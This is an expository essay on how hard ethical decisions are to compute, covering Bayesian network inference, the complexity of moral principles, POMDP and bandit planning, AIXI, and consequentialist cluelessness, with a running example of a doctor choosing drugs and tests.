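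The search for the best act gets much longer when an agent can combine acts whose effects interact. An ointment worth 5 units of welfare and a tablet worth 4 may be worth 9 together, or 15 if the tablet helps the skin absorb the ointment, or −50 if they react with each other. A doctor therefore has to evaluate every combination, and every order of treatment if the order matters too.

| Treatments available | One only | One or two | Any set | Any set, in any order |
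| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

With a limit of two treatments out of *n*, the number of possible answers grows like *n*², which is still polynomial. Without a limit, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of treatments and more than *n*! ordered plans (*n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). At a billion answers a second, checking every ordered plan for 20 treatments would take about 210 years.

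If the values of the treatments add up, the problem disappears. The doctor looks up each treatment separately and prescribes every one with a positive value, so 20 treatments require only 20 lookups. *Avoiding Undesired Choices Using Intelligent Adaptive Systems* (2014), which models how people choose from a set of items, assumes additive utilities partly for this reason. It also gives a counterexample, in which a good bun and good beef together may improve a hamburger by more than the sum of what each adds alone.

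Additive values don't make the choice easy if the doctor also has a budget. She then faces the same NP-hard problem as the traveller with a weight limit on his bag. Even a short list of interactions can make the choice hard. Suppose that each of 20 drugs does one unit of good, but certain pairs are poisonous together. The doctor can write down everything she needs to know in 210 entries, one for each drug and each pair. The best prescription is the largest set of drugs with no poisonous pair, and finding that set is a standard NP-hard problem.

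### Predicting without an oracle

Real agents have to work out the probabilities for themselves. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow to each variable from the variables that directly influence it. Each variable has a small table of its probabilities given the values of those influences.

In the drug case, suppose that half of all patients with the complaint work with solvents, and that condition 1 affects 80 per cent of those who do and 20 per cent of those who don't. The network has an arrow from the patient's job to his condition and another from his condition to the result of the test, which is right 95 per cent of the time. Before the doctor knows anything about the patient, the probability of condition 1 is still 0.5. If she learns that he works with solvents, it rises to 0.8. If the test then indicates condition 1, it rises to 0.76 / 0.77, or about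 0.987. Drug B now has an expected utility of 85.7, so she should prescribe it, whereas with the test result alone she should have prescribed drug A.

Networks save a lot of space. A complete table of probabilities for every combination of 30 yes-or-no variables needs over a billion entries. If no variable in a network has more than two arrows pointing to it, 120 entries are enough. Some networks also shorten the calculations. If the 30 variables form a chain, the doctor can calculate the probabilities for the second from those for the first, then the third from the second, and so on. This takes about four multiplications per link, or 116 in total, whereas adding up the separate combinations would take hundreds of millions of steps.

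Other networks offer no such shortcut, as the problem of the host with three tables and guests who are enemies shows. This problem can be written as a network in which each guest gets a table at random. The network has a variable for each pair of enemies, which is true if they sit apart, and a final variable that is true if every pair sits apart. The probability that the final variable is true is above zero if and only if an acceptable seating plan exists. (Replacing the final variable with a chain of running checks, one pair at a time, keeps the probability tables small.) A program that could always tell quickly whether a probability in a network is above zero could therefore also quickly solve the seating problem, which is NP-hard.

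The computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof uses logical formulas in place of the guests in this example. Exact probabilities would show both whether an acceptable plan exists and how many there are. Ten guests can sit at three tables in 59,049 ways, so multiplying the final variable's probability by 59,049 gives the number of acceptable plans. Stenseke notes that exact inference is as hard as a whole class of such counting problems.

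### Approximate probabilities

A doctor seldom needs an exact probability. If her probability for condition 1 is off by at most 0.01, her estimate of drug B's expected utility is off by at most 11 points, because a cure and death are 1,100 points apart. The error can change her choice between A and B only if the correct probability is within 0.01 of 0.973, and then the patient loses at most 11 points of expected utility.

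A computer can estimate a probability by running the network many times, choosing each variable's value at random according to its table, and counting how often the event happens. With 10,000 runs, the estimate is within one percentage point about 95 per cent of the time, however large the network.

This works badly once the doctor has observed something, because she can count only the runs that match her observations. If she has recorded 30 independent facts about her patient, each with an even chance of being true, only about one run in a billion will match. Better methods discard fewer runs, but in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating probabilities given observations is NP-hard as well. So, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method gives a good approximation for every network and every set of observations.

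Exact inference is fast, however, in chains, trees, and networks that are nearly trees. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that approximation is also fast if no probability in the tables is too close to zero. Stenseke worries that the real world may not have these features, and that an agent who assumes them may get causes and effects wrong. For example, treating the errors of the doctor's two tests as independent keeps the network simple, but if the tests are in fact wrong together, she would do better to give drug A without any tests.

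### Which ethical theory is cheapest to follow?

Many people who design ethical machines think that rules are easier to compute than consequences. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) tested this idea by working out how hard it is to judge a finished plan under several moral principles. Their model consists of a starting state, the possible actions with their effects, and a utility for each action and each fact. It has no probabilities. The value of a plan's outcome is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold at the end.

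In the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway tram from five people to one. If the five people's survival is worth 5 and their deaths −5, and the one person's survival is worth 1 and his death −1, then pulling the lever gives a total of 4 and doing nothing gives −4.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act-based deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | Linear |
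| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would never avoid a harm it ends with | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological test, aims at something good and nothing bad, does not use harm as a means, and does more good than harm | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan would avoid any harm it ends with | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no other plan would lead to a higher total | PSPACE-complete |

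("Co-NP" is the mirror image of NP: if the answer is no, a computer can check a proof of that in polynomial time. To show that a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle, one only has to name the actions to leave out.)

Deontology takes little computation here because a computer can read through the plan once and look for an action with a negative utility. Judging a plan by utilitarian standards means comparing it with everything else the agent could have brought about. This can be as hard as solving a planning puzzle, such as whether a hospital can move patients between crowded wards until a certain bed is free. If giving a patient a blanket is worth 1 point, and another benefit worth 1 point becomes available only when the bed is free, then the plan "give him the blanket" is best if and only if no series of moves frees the bed. A method for judging even this one-step plan would therefore solve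 the puzzle, and general puzzles of this kind are PSPACE-hard. Lindner and colleagues prove their result with the same construction.

The problem is hard even though the values in the model are additive. Adding up the values of the facts in a final state is quick, but the agent can't value actions one by one because they make one another possible. The table also shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on whether a principle is consequentialist. Checking a plan against Asimov's law, which is a rule, takes as much computation as checking it against utilitarianism, because both require comparing the plan with every available alternative. Even deontology becomes hard to compute if the agent has a duty to achieve something, since finding a series of permitted actions that frees the bed means solving the original puzzle.

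Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, instead found that consequentialism and deontology are in equivalent complexity classes and that hedonism requires less computation than either. He gave each theory a "satisfaction condition", which an agent must meet to follow the theory, and worked out how long meeting it takes.

The two analyses are compatible because they use "deontology" for different procedures. Lindner and colleagues give their machine a list of which actions are bad in themselves, so it doesn't have to work that out. Other versions of deontology require more computation. Stenseke considers an agent who follows the Golden Rule by checking each act against her own preferences. With 10 possible acts and 20 preferences, she needs 200 checks. If she checks the preferences of 1,000 other people instead, she needs 200,000, and she also has to know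 what those people want. A Kantian who asks what would happen if everyone acted on her principle has to predict the behaviour of a whole society. Theories as broad as consequentialism and deontology have no single complexity, so a comparison applies only to the versions that someone has formalised.

### Turning calculations into rules

An agent can also calculate once and store the answer as a rule. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, measured how much time this saves. They simulated worlds with ten situations and gave each possible action in a situation a random value between −40 and 40. Each program made 300 decisions and learned an action's value only by trying it.

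One program tried every action in each situation, saved the values, and compared them all whenever that situation came up again. A second took the first action it found with a positive value. A third explored like the first, but then saved the best action for each situation as a rule and stopped comparing. All three stabilised after about 100 decisions. The second program was much faster than the first, but its results were only satisfactory. The third reached the best values with a twentieth of the computation the first needed.

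Stenseke and Balkenius call the program that saved rules a hybrid of consequentialism and deontology, but the experiment doesn't show that deontology is efficient. All the rules came from comparing consequences, and storing an answer instead of computing it 30 times is ordinary programming practice. The saving also depends on the same ten situations recurring unchanged. A doctor who describes her patients by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion possible situations and will rarely see one twice, so she needs rules that cover many cases at once, and these will be wrong for some patients. She also can't explore as the programs did, because she would have to give patients drugs B and C to find out which one is fatal.

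### Utility functions that keep choices separate

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022), the economist Modibo Camara asked which utility functions let an agent maximise expected utility quickly when a decision has many parts. The agent's attitude to risk can link the parts even if they don't affect one another physically.

Suppose wet and dry winters are equally likely, and one clinic has a programme that will save 10 people in a wet winter and nobody in a dry one. A second clinic can copy this programme or choose one that saves 10 people only in a dry winter. If utility is the number of people saved, the second clinic's options are equally good, because each brings the expected total to 10. If utility is the square root of the total, copying gives an expected utility of 0.5 × √20, or 2.24, and choosing the dry-winter programme gives √10, or 3.16, so the second clinic can't choose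 well without knowing what the first has done. With 30 clinics and two programmes for each, there are more than a billion combinations.

Camara proved that such links are generally intractable. Suppose an agent satisfies the expected-utility axioms, treats all parts of the decision alike, and can choose in polynomial time from any menu of this kind. Then her utility must be a sum with a separate term for each part, so she can handle the parts one at a time. If she may treat the parts differently, her utility can include some interactions between them, but only a limited number. The theorem relies on the standard assumption that some problems in NP have no fast solution.

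Total welfare has the required form if each part of the decision affects different people. So does the sum of the square roots of each person's welfare, which gives priority to the worse off, but the square root of total welfare doesn't. The theorem therefore gives a utilitarian a practical reason to let utility rise in proportion to total welfare, a premise that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't support. The reason is only practical, because a function that is easy to maximise may still be the wrong one. If the programmes competed for the same nurses, the clinics' choices would become linked again, whatever the utility function.

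An agent with a more awkward utility function can still look for a nearly optimal choice. *Maximizing Expected Utility for Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2010) gives fast approximation methods for several classes of utility function, including ones that rise more and more slowly, like the square root. For these functions, the agent can choose any margin, such as 1 per cent, and find a plan within that margin of the best in polynomial time, although smaller margins take longer. The methods apply only to problems with suitable structure, such as finding a route when travel times are uncertain, so they don't conflict with Camara's theorem about arbitrary menus.

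Camara also found that an agent who can't compute the best choice may get better results from shortcuts that violate the expected-utility axioms than from any fast method that obeys them. This weakens the case for imposing the axioms on real agents. An agent who makes all her choices consistent by using a simple utility function instead of her own can do worse by her own function.

### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

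Stenseke concludes from these and other hardness results that "perfect moral machines are impossible", meaning machines that always find the best answer efficiently. The results support a more limited claim.

A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that it is intractable only if we assume that P differs from NP, which was still unproved in December 2026. Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE either, so Stenseke is mistaken when he writes in a footnote that PSPACE-hard problems stay intractable whether or not P equals NP. Lindner and colleagues' result for utilitarianism rests on a safer assumption than an NP-hardness result, since P could differ from PSPACE even if it equalled NP. The count of 2ⁿ − 1 answers from the oracle needs no such assumption, because if any combination of drugs could have any value, the doctor can't be sure which is best until she has looked at them all.

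The practical importance of the P versus NP question is also easy to exaggerate. A method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but with 20 drugs it would take about 10¹³⁰ steps.

Hardness results also concern the worst case. If P differs from NP, every fast program for Bayesian inference fails on some networks, but these may be very different from the networks that describe real patients. Complexity theory also doesn't rule out a machine that faces a fixed list of situations and stores the best act for each. Stenseke grants that for some NP-hard problems, solving time grows steeply only with one feature of the input, such as how tangled a network is, and size matters little. Given the assumptions, the results do rule out a general method that is fast and exactly right for every possible problem.

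Whether a problem counts as hard depends on how it is written down. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) points out that an agent who has a decision tree, a diagram of every choice and every chance event in order, can find the plan with the highest expected utility in time polynomial in the size of the tree. She works backward from the ends of the branches, as the doctor did with her two tests. But if the doctor plans 20 tests with two possible results each, the tree has over a million branches, and each further test doubles that number. Writing the problem as a tree doesn't shorten the calculation, which counts as polynomial only because its running time is measured against the size of the tree.

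Finally, a machine can choose very well without finding the best act. Stenseke concentrates on exact solutions because an approximation needs a standard for how close is close enough, and he imagines a dilemma in which the best outcome is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. That would be a serious failure, but an agent who maximises expected utility already has a scale for such losses. If the machine chooses a treatment worth 84 when the best is worth 84.4, the patient loses 0.4 points, less than a tenth of what he loses by taking one test. A proof that exact answers are intractable doesn't establish whether a machine can get that close, which depends on the problem.

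### Does longtermism require impossible calculations?

Longtermists hold that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now. *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Cooper's theorem to argue that longtermism may be unable to guide action. The post assumes that people should make real sacrifices now to reduce the chance of an event that could happen and would be bad enough, but should make none to prevent something that can't happen, such as Venus leaving its orbit tomorrow and hitting the Earth. People must therefore be able to tell which disasters are possible. The post treats a theory of the world as a Bayesian network and a possible disaster as a variable with a probability above zero. Deciding whether a variable has such a probability is NP-hard, so, if P differs from NP, no efficient method does it for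 every theory and every disaster.

One reply is to give every disaster some positive probability and ask only which ones are likely enough to matter. According to the post, people would then spend more and more on less and less likely catastrophes. This is a problem for anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, but it has nothing to do with computing time, and Tarsney and others raise it without mentioning complexity. For an agent whose stakes are limited, it hardly matters whether a probability is zero or one in a trillion, but she needs to know whether it is above some threshold. Getting a guaranteed answer to that question for every network is also NP-hard, according to the post.

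Sampling is the natural way around that problem. The author objects that it can't always take account of observations, as Dagum and Luby showed, and that precise estimates take too long. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs, so if an estimate within 0.05 takes a minute, an estimate within 0.0001 takes about 174 days. The figures are correct, but a faster computer or a thousand computers together would cut the time to hours. The computing time becomes prohibitive only for much smaller probabilities, such as one in a trillion.

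Commenters on the post raised the more damaging objection that forecasters do produce probabilities, so their models must be simple enough to compute and should be judged by how well they predict. The author replies that someone who calls a disaster possible may be contradicting her other beliefs and have no practical way to find out. That is true, but it applies to beliefs on every subject.

Other commenters objected that the argument proves too much. Saving a drowning child also has effects that spread through the whole future, and working out whether they are good on balance is just as hard. The author, who recommends that effective altruists return to helping people in danger now, answers that we have well-tested models of what happens to drowning children and of climate change, but not of disasters from advanced AI, for which the estimates he discusses came from a survey of researchers.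 This is a reasonable ground for caution, but it is a point about evidence, because forecasters would still have to decide which network to use even if someone proved that P equals NP and found a fast method for every network.

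## The cost of planning ahead under uncertainty

An agent who plans several steps ahead has to choose between whole plans, and a good plan covers everything she might observe. Suppose a doctor will see a patient five times. At each visit she can order a test or give one of three drugs, and afterwards she observes one of two results. Her plan needs one act for the first visit, two for the second (one for each result she might have seen), then four, eight and sixteen. She has four options for each of these 31 acts, which gives 4³¹, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, possible plans, and a computer checking a billion plans a second would need about 146 years to check them all.

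The Bellman equation saves most of this work, because the doctor can work backward and settle each entry separately. She then has to consider histories, which are sequences of acts and observations. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) gives the number of histories over *d* steps as (actions × observations)ᵈ. Five visits have 8⁵, or 32,768, histories, which a computer can handle easily. But each further visit multiplies the number by eight, and 20 visits have more than 10¹⁸ histories, a problem researchers call the curse of history.

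In some problems, planning ahead takes much less computation because many histories lead to the same belief. In the drug case, 20 tests have over a million possible sequences of results, but the doctor's belief depends only on how many results favour each condition, so she can end up with only 21 different beliefs.

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the agent learns unknown probabilities by counting outcomes, this merging helps less. A doctor with two untried ointments could have any of four sets of counts after one patient, 10 after two, 20 after three and 176,851 after 100. With ten untried ointments, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible sets after 100 patients.

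### How hard planning is in general

| Problem | Difficulty | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDP (visible state) | Polynomial time | The problem lists every state |
| POMDP with a last step | PSPACE-complete | The number of steps is no larger than the problem's description |
| The same, without observations | NP-complete | As above |
| POMDP with no last step | Undecidable | The question is whether any policy exceeds an exact value |
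| Restless bandit | PSPACE-hard | Holds even if nothing happens by chance |
| Network of queues | Exponential time | The description is much shorter than a list of states |

Planning is tractable if the agent can see the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is complete for P, so it can be solved in polynomial time, but using many processors at once probably won't make solving it much faster.

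"Polynomial" here refers to the number of states, and a patient described by 30 yes-or-no facts can be in over a billion states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, studied a problem with a short description and a huge number of visible states. In a hospital version, patients move between departments, and a manager decides whom each department treats next and where some of them go afterwards. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no method that runs in time polynomial in the length of the description, so this one has none either, whether or not P equals NP.

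When the state is hidden, planning is hard even if the problem has few states and a short description. Planning for a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) resembles generalised geography, the game of naming towns, with chance as the opponent. If the horizon is no longer than the number of states, the problem is in PSPACE, as the game is, because an algorithm can search the tree of possible moves one branch at a time and reuse the memory. "The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes" (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that it is also PSPACE-hard.

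According to the same paper, the optimal policy for some POMDPs probably has no form that is both small enough to store and fast enough to use. For these problems, even years of computing in advance would probably not give an agent a stored rule that produces each optimal action quickly.

Accepting a nearly optimal policy doesn't generally make the problem easier either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a study of several kinds of POMDP, shows that fast algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. Like other hardness results, these concern the worst case, and a particular POMDP can be easy to solve, as the drug case shows.

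### Planning without a last step

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP without a last step, whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. They adapted an older result about machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether some string makes it accept with more than a given probability. In planning, actions correspond to the symbols. The best sequence of actions may be of any length, so an agent can't conclude from a long, failed search that no good sequence exists.

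The theorem also covers discounted rewards, but it matters less there because an agent can approximate the best value as closely as she likes. If γ is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 100, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 1 point in total, so she can ignore it. The calculation may still be infeasible, because with four actions and two observations there are about 4 × 10⁵⁹ possible histories of 66 steps.

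Without discounting, even approximation is undecidable. A utilitarian who counts distant welfare as much as present welfare therefore faces a harder problem than an agent who discounts, unless she thinks the process has some chance of ending at every step, which works like a discount factor.

### Restless bandits

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between several slot machines, or "arms". In the ordinary version, arms that the agent doesn't play stay as they are. The doctor's choice between ointments fits this version because her beliefs about an ointment change only when she uses it. The statistician John Gittins showed how to calculate an index for each arm from that arm alone. An agent who discounts future rewards at a constant rate does best by always playing the arm with the highest index. With ten ointments, the doctor can do ten separate calculations instead of listing the 5 ×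 10²¹ sets of counts.

In a restless bandit, the arms that aren't chosen change as well. A nurse who can visit one patient a day faces this problem, because the patients she doesn't visit get better or worse in the meantime. If each of ten patients can be in ten states, the group can be in ten billion. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even when every patient's course is perfectly predictable.

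A nurse who wants to minimise costs can't count on finding even an approximately optimal strategy. According to a theorem in *Minimizing Cost Rather Than Maximizing Reward in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), it is PSPACE-hard to find a strategy whose cost is within any fixed factor of the minimum, even if every cost is 0 or 1.

Special cases are easier. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) describes a fast method that guarantees nearly half of the best possible average reward for a class of problems that includes choosing between radio channels. But a small change in the conditions can remove such a guarantee. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) covers arms whose chance of changing only rises with the time since the agent last played them. If that chance may also fall, no fast method guarantees any fixed share of the best reward, unless P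 equals NP.

### AIXI

A Bayesian agent needs a set of hypotheses about its environment. The largest set that researchers commonly study contains every environment that a computer program can describe. AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learning agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, assigns a prior probability to each of these environments, with higher probabilities for those that shorter programs can describe. It updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule and chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

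No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out how far from computable it is. They argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, meaning a program could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right one, even if nobody could tell when it had. The original AIXI fails this test for two reasons. If two actions are equal in value, a program that keeps refining its estimates of both may switch between them forever. The original definition also includes only futures in which the environment never stops producing observations, and no program can always identify those.

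Leike and Hutter fixed both faults by letting the agent take any action within a small margin of the best and by defining its values one step at a time. The resulting agent is limit computable, but still not computable. An agent that knows which computable environment it is in can compute a nearly optimal policy, though the computation can take far too long. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that such an agent can stop calculating once later rewards are too small to matter.

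The prior is a separate problem because it favours short programs, and which programs are short depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for an agent that only predicts, since changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts may never recover from a bad choice.

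Leike and Hutter's main example is a "dogmatic" prior. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 1, and a doctor is 91 per cent sure that departing from the standard treatment even once will bring zero welfare for ever. She expects nothing unusual as long as she follows the standard treatment, which is worth 0.2. Trying anything else is worth at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, so she never does, and she never sees any evidence against her fear. Leike and Hutter show how to build such a prior for any computable policy. The agent follows the policy unless the policy's expected reward falls below a threshold, which can be any positive number, however small.

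An agent can escape a dogmatic prior by exploring more than that prior recommends, but it then no longer maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs. More computing power would not help the dogmatic doctor, who has already calculated correctly.

### Sampling beliefs and searching trees

Practical planners look for good plans rather than exactly optimal ones. One approach is to calculate the best plan only for a sample of beliefs and use the plan for the nearest one when acting. In the drug case, if the probability of condition 1 changes by 0.001, the expected utility of any plan changes by at most about 1.1 points, so the best plan for one belief loses at most about 2.2 points at a belief that close. With 501 evenly spaced beliefs, every belief is within 0.001 of a sampled one, so this limit holds everywhere. But an equally fine grid over ten conditions has about 6 × 10¹⁸ points,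 so planners concentrate on beliefs that the agent is likely to reach, and the loss is guaranteed to be small only near those.

Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the agent's present belief, tries promising actions more often, and averages the results. As the number of simulations grows, its estimate converges to the best expected value. Laouar and colleagues prove that, for their version, the error shrinks at best like one over the square root of the number of simulations, so halving it takes about four times as many. This rate leaves out a constant that depends on the problem and the depth of the search. Some POMDPs probably have no fast approximation method, so the constant for them must be enormous.

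Their version saves work by ignoring observations that make little difference. At each belief, the planner compares the value of planning for every possible observation with the value of planning as if it would see nothing. If ignoring the observation loses no more than a fraction κ of the value, it does so. For *d* steps, the total loss is at most

κ × R_max / (1 − γ) × (1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest size of any single reward. With rewards between −10 and 10, γ = 0.9, κ = 0.01 and five steps, the loss is at most about 4.1. With the utility of death at −1000, the bound rises to about 410, which is no help to a doctor whose two-test plan beats drug A by 14.4. The bound is so loose because it allows for a reward of −1000 at every step, although a patient can die only once. The actual loss may be much smaller.

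Laouar and colleagues measure the loss as a fraction so that the same κ will suit problems with rewards of any size. Multiplying every utility by a positive number leaves this fraction unchanged, but adding a number to each changes it. Utilities have no natural zero, so whoever sets κ must also choose one. In the doctor's case, testing raises her expected utility from 70 to 84.4, a gain of 17 per cent of the higher figure, so with κ = 0.05 she plans to use the results. If she adds 1,000 to the utility of every outcome, testing raises the figure from 1,070 to 1,084.4, a gain of 1.3 per cent, so she ignores the tests and gives drug A.

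In experiments, the method earned more reward than three other methods at tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks, and catching a target using noisy distance readings. The last task has about 1.5 million possible observations. In the rock task, a planner that ignored all observations did better than standard tree search because it could look further ahead with the same amount of computation.

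### Posterior sampling and learned policies

Posterior sampling avoids planning over beliefs altogether, because the agent plans for only one possible MDP at a time and draws a new one for each episode. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, prove a limit on the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses on average compared with an agent that knew the true MDP from the start. Apart from slowly growing factors, the limit is proportional to

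H × √(I × T)

where H is the length of an episode, T is the total number of steps, and I is how much the agent expects to learn about the environment in that time. If I grows slowly, four times as many steps only about double the total regret, so the average loss per step roughly halves.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the state, knows the rewards and starts afresh in each episode. It also assumes an oracle that finds the best policy for every MDP the agent draws, so the analysis doesn't count the computation this takes. And low average regret over many episodes may matter little to the first patient in the drug case, whom this method is as likely to kill as to cure.

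Meta-learning moves computation to an earlier stage by training a program on many tasks drawn from a prior, so that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) groups this with Bayes-adaptive planning because both aim at the best balance between exploring and collecting reward. A program that achieved the highest possible average reward over tasks from the prior would be Bayes-optimal for that prior. But training may not find such a program, and the program may do poorly on tasks unlike those it trained on. The 1987 result about advance computation also applies, because a trained network is a compact policy that answers quickly, and some POMDPs probably have no optimal policy of that kind.

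### Active inference has the same costs

Replacing expected utility with expected free energy leaves the tree of possible futures just as large. An agent that uses sophisticated inference scores each action after each possible observation, so for five visits it works through the same 32,768 histories. Since such an agent maximises reward in the limit of large β, a fast exact method for sophisticated inference would also solve PSPACE-hard POMDPs.

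The standard scheme, which can't adapt its plan to test results, needs less computation because five visits allow only 4⁵, or 1,024, fixed sequences of actions. But that number still grows exponentially with the number of visits. If the observations carry no information and β is large, finding the sequence with the lowest expected free energy amounts to planning without observations, which is NP-complete. Searching a restricted set of beliefs reduces the computation for each update, but in general nobody can say how much reward the approximation will lose.

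An information bonus can sometimes replace looking further ahead, as it did in Cooper and Velasquez's diagnosis task, but it can also waste effort. One competing method that Laouar and colleagues tested had a bonus for observations that were hard to predict. It did worst on all three tasks because it looked for information that had no bearing on reward. Active inference uses information gain, which is a better measure because it excludes pure noise, but an agent can still gain information about parts of the hidden state that don't affect reward.

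### Cluelessness

A planner can only be as good as its starting probabilities, and a consequentialist seems to need probabilities for unforeseeable effects. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are so ignorant of the distant effects of our acts that consequentialism can't guide us. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, explains how small acts can have large effects. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay yourself and her by a few seconds, and then the people you both meet. Sooner or later this changes when some couple conceives a child, and a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do then counts among the effects of helping.

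An act's unforeseeable effects don't fade over time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. Suppose that helping adds 1 unit of welfare, and that it also has 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each independently and equally likely to add or subtract 1. On average, their total will be about 80 units above or below zero. Helping therefore has only a 50.4 per cent chance of leading to a better outcome than not helping.

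The expected gain from helping is still exactly 1. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. Greaves argues that the agent should give both stories the same probability, so their effects cancel in the expected value, even though the actual effects won't cancel. She also rejects Feldman's argument that expected values are even harder to know than actual ones. To choose between two acts, the agent needs only the difference between their expected values and can leave out whatever is the same for both.

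Lenman objects that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The unrestricted principle leads to contradictions. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you might give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not. You might also give it a much lower probability, because the book could be any of a dozen colours. Greaves concedes this but thinks some restricted version must be true. Medical researchers, for example, often start with a flat prior when they estimate whether a drug works. Her defence is convincing for the old lady, because each story has an exact mirror image, whereas nothing singles out one way of dividing up the colours.

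In other cases there are no mirror images. Greaves calls a choice complex if the agent has some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes population size for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are about different things, so the agent has no reason to assume that they balance.

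Suppose a donation brings 60 units of welfare directly, plus 200 if a larger population is good and minus 200 if it is bad. If *q* is the probability that it is good, the expected value is 400q − 140, which is positive when *q* is above 0.35. An agent who can settle on a single *q* can simply follow the formula. Greaves explores the idea that the evidence may instead require her to keep a range of probabilities, say from 0.2 to 0.7. The expected value then runs from −60 to 140, and she needs a new rule:

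- Under a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better for every probability in the range. She may donate or not.
- Under a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better for any probability in the range. Both donating and not donating fail, so nothing she can do is permissible.
- Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether she may donate.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem of cluelessness is worse than she believes. *consequentialism and cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends ordinary judgements of expected value against unseen high stakes, and argues that what matters doesn't depend on whether we can track it. That is a fair defence of consequentialism as a criterion of rightness, but it doesn't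 help a donor who has to decide. Greaves argues that non-consequentialists face the problem too, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

A faster computer would help the donor if she already had the relevant data and hadn't worked out what they imply, but not if the data fit every *q* from 0.2 to 0.7. Similarly, in the drug case, the doctor can't find out by calculation alone whether her two tests go wrong independently. She has to check them against patients whose condition she knows.

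The donor may be able to decide whether to look for evidence even if she can't decide whether to donate. If research could establish whether a larger population is good, she would donate only if it was, and her expected gain would be 260*q*. Without the research, her best expected gain is the larger of 0 and 400*q* − 140. The difference is at least 42 units for every *q* in her range, so research that costs less than that is worth doing whichever probability is right.

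## Averaging over possible utilities and the problem of a common scale

A doctor who is 98 per cent sure that her patient has condition 1 should prescribe drug B if partial relief is worth 70 units of welfare, and drug A if it is worth 90. If she thinks the two figures equally likely, she could treat doubt about utilities like doubt about facts and take the average. Partial relief would then be worth 80, just above drug B's expected utility of 78, so she would prescribe A. Whether she may do this depends on what she is unsure of and on whether the possible utilities share a common scale.

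### Four reasons for not knowing the utilities

The doctor may not know what her patient prefers, even if he knows very well how much an itch bothers him. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) assumes that a true utility function exists but that the person modelling the decision has incomplete information about it. The patient may also be unsure of his own preferences. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, describes a shopper who must choose between an apple and a banana and has never tasted a banana.

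A decision-maker may know what each of two patients, Ann and Bob, prefers and still not know how to compare their utilities. Each patient's choices between gambles fix utilities on that patient's own scale, but neither set of choices shows how many of Bob's units equal one of Ann's.

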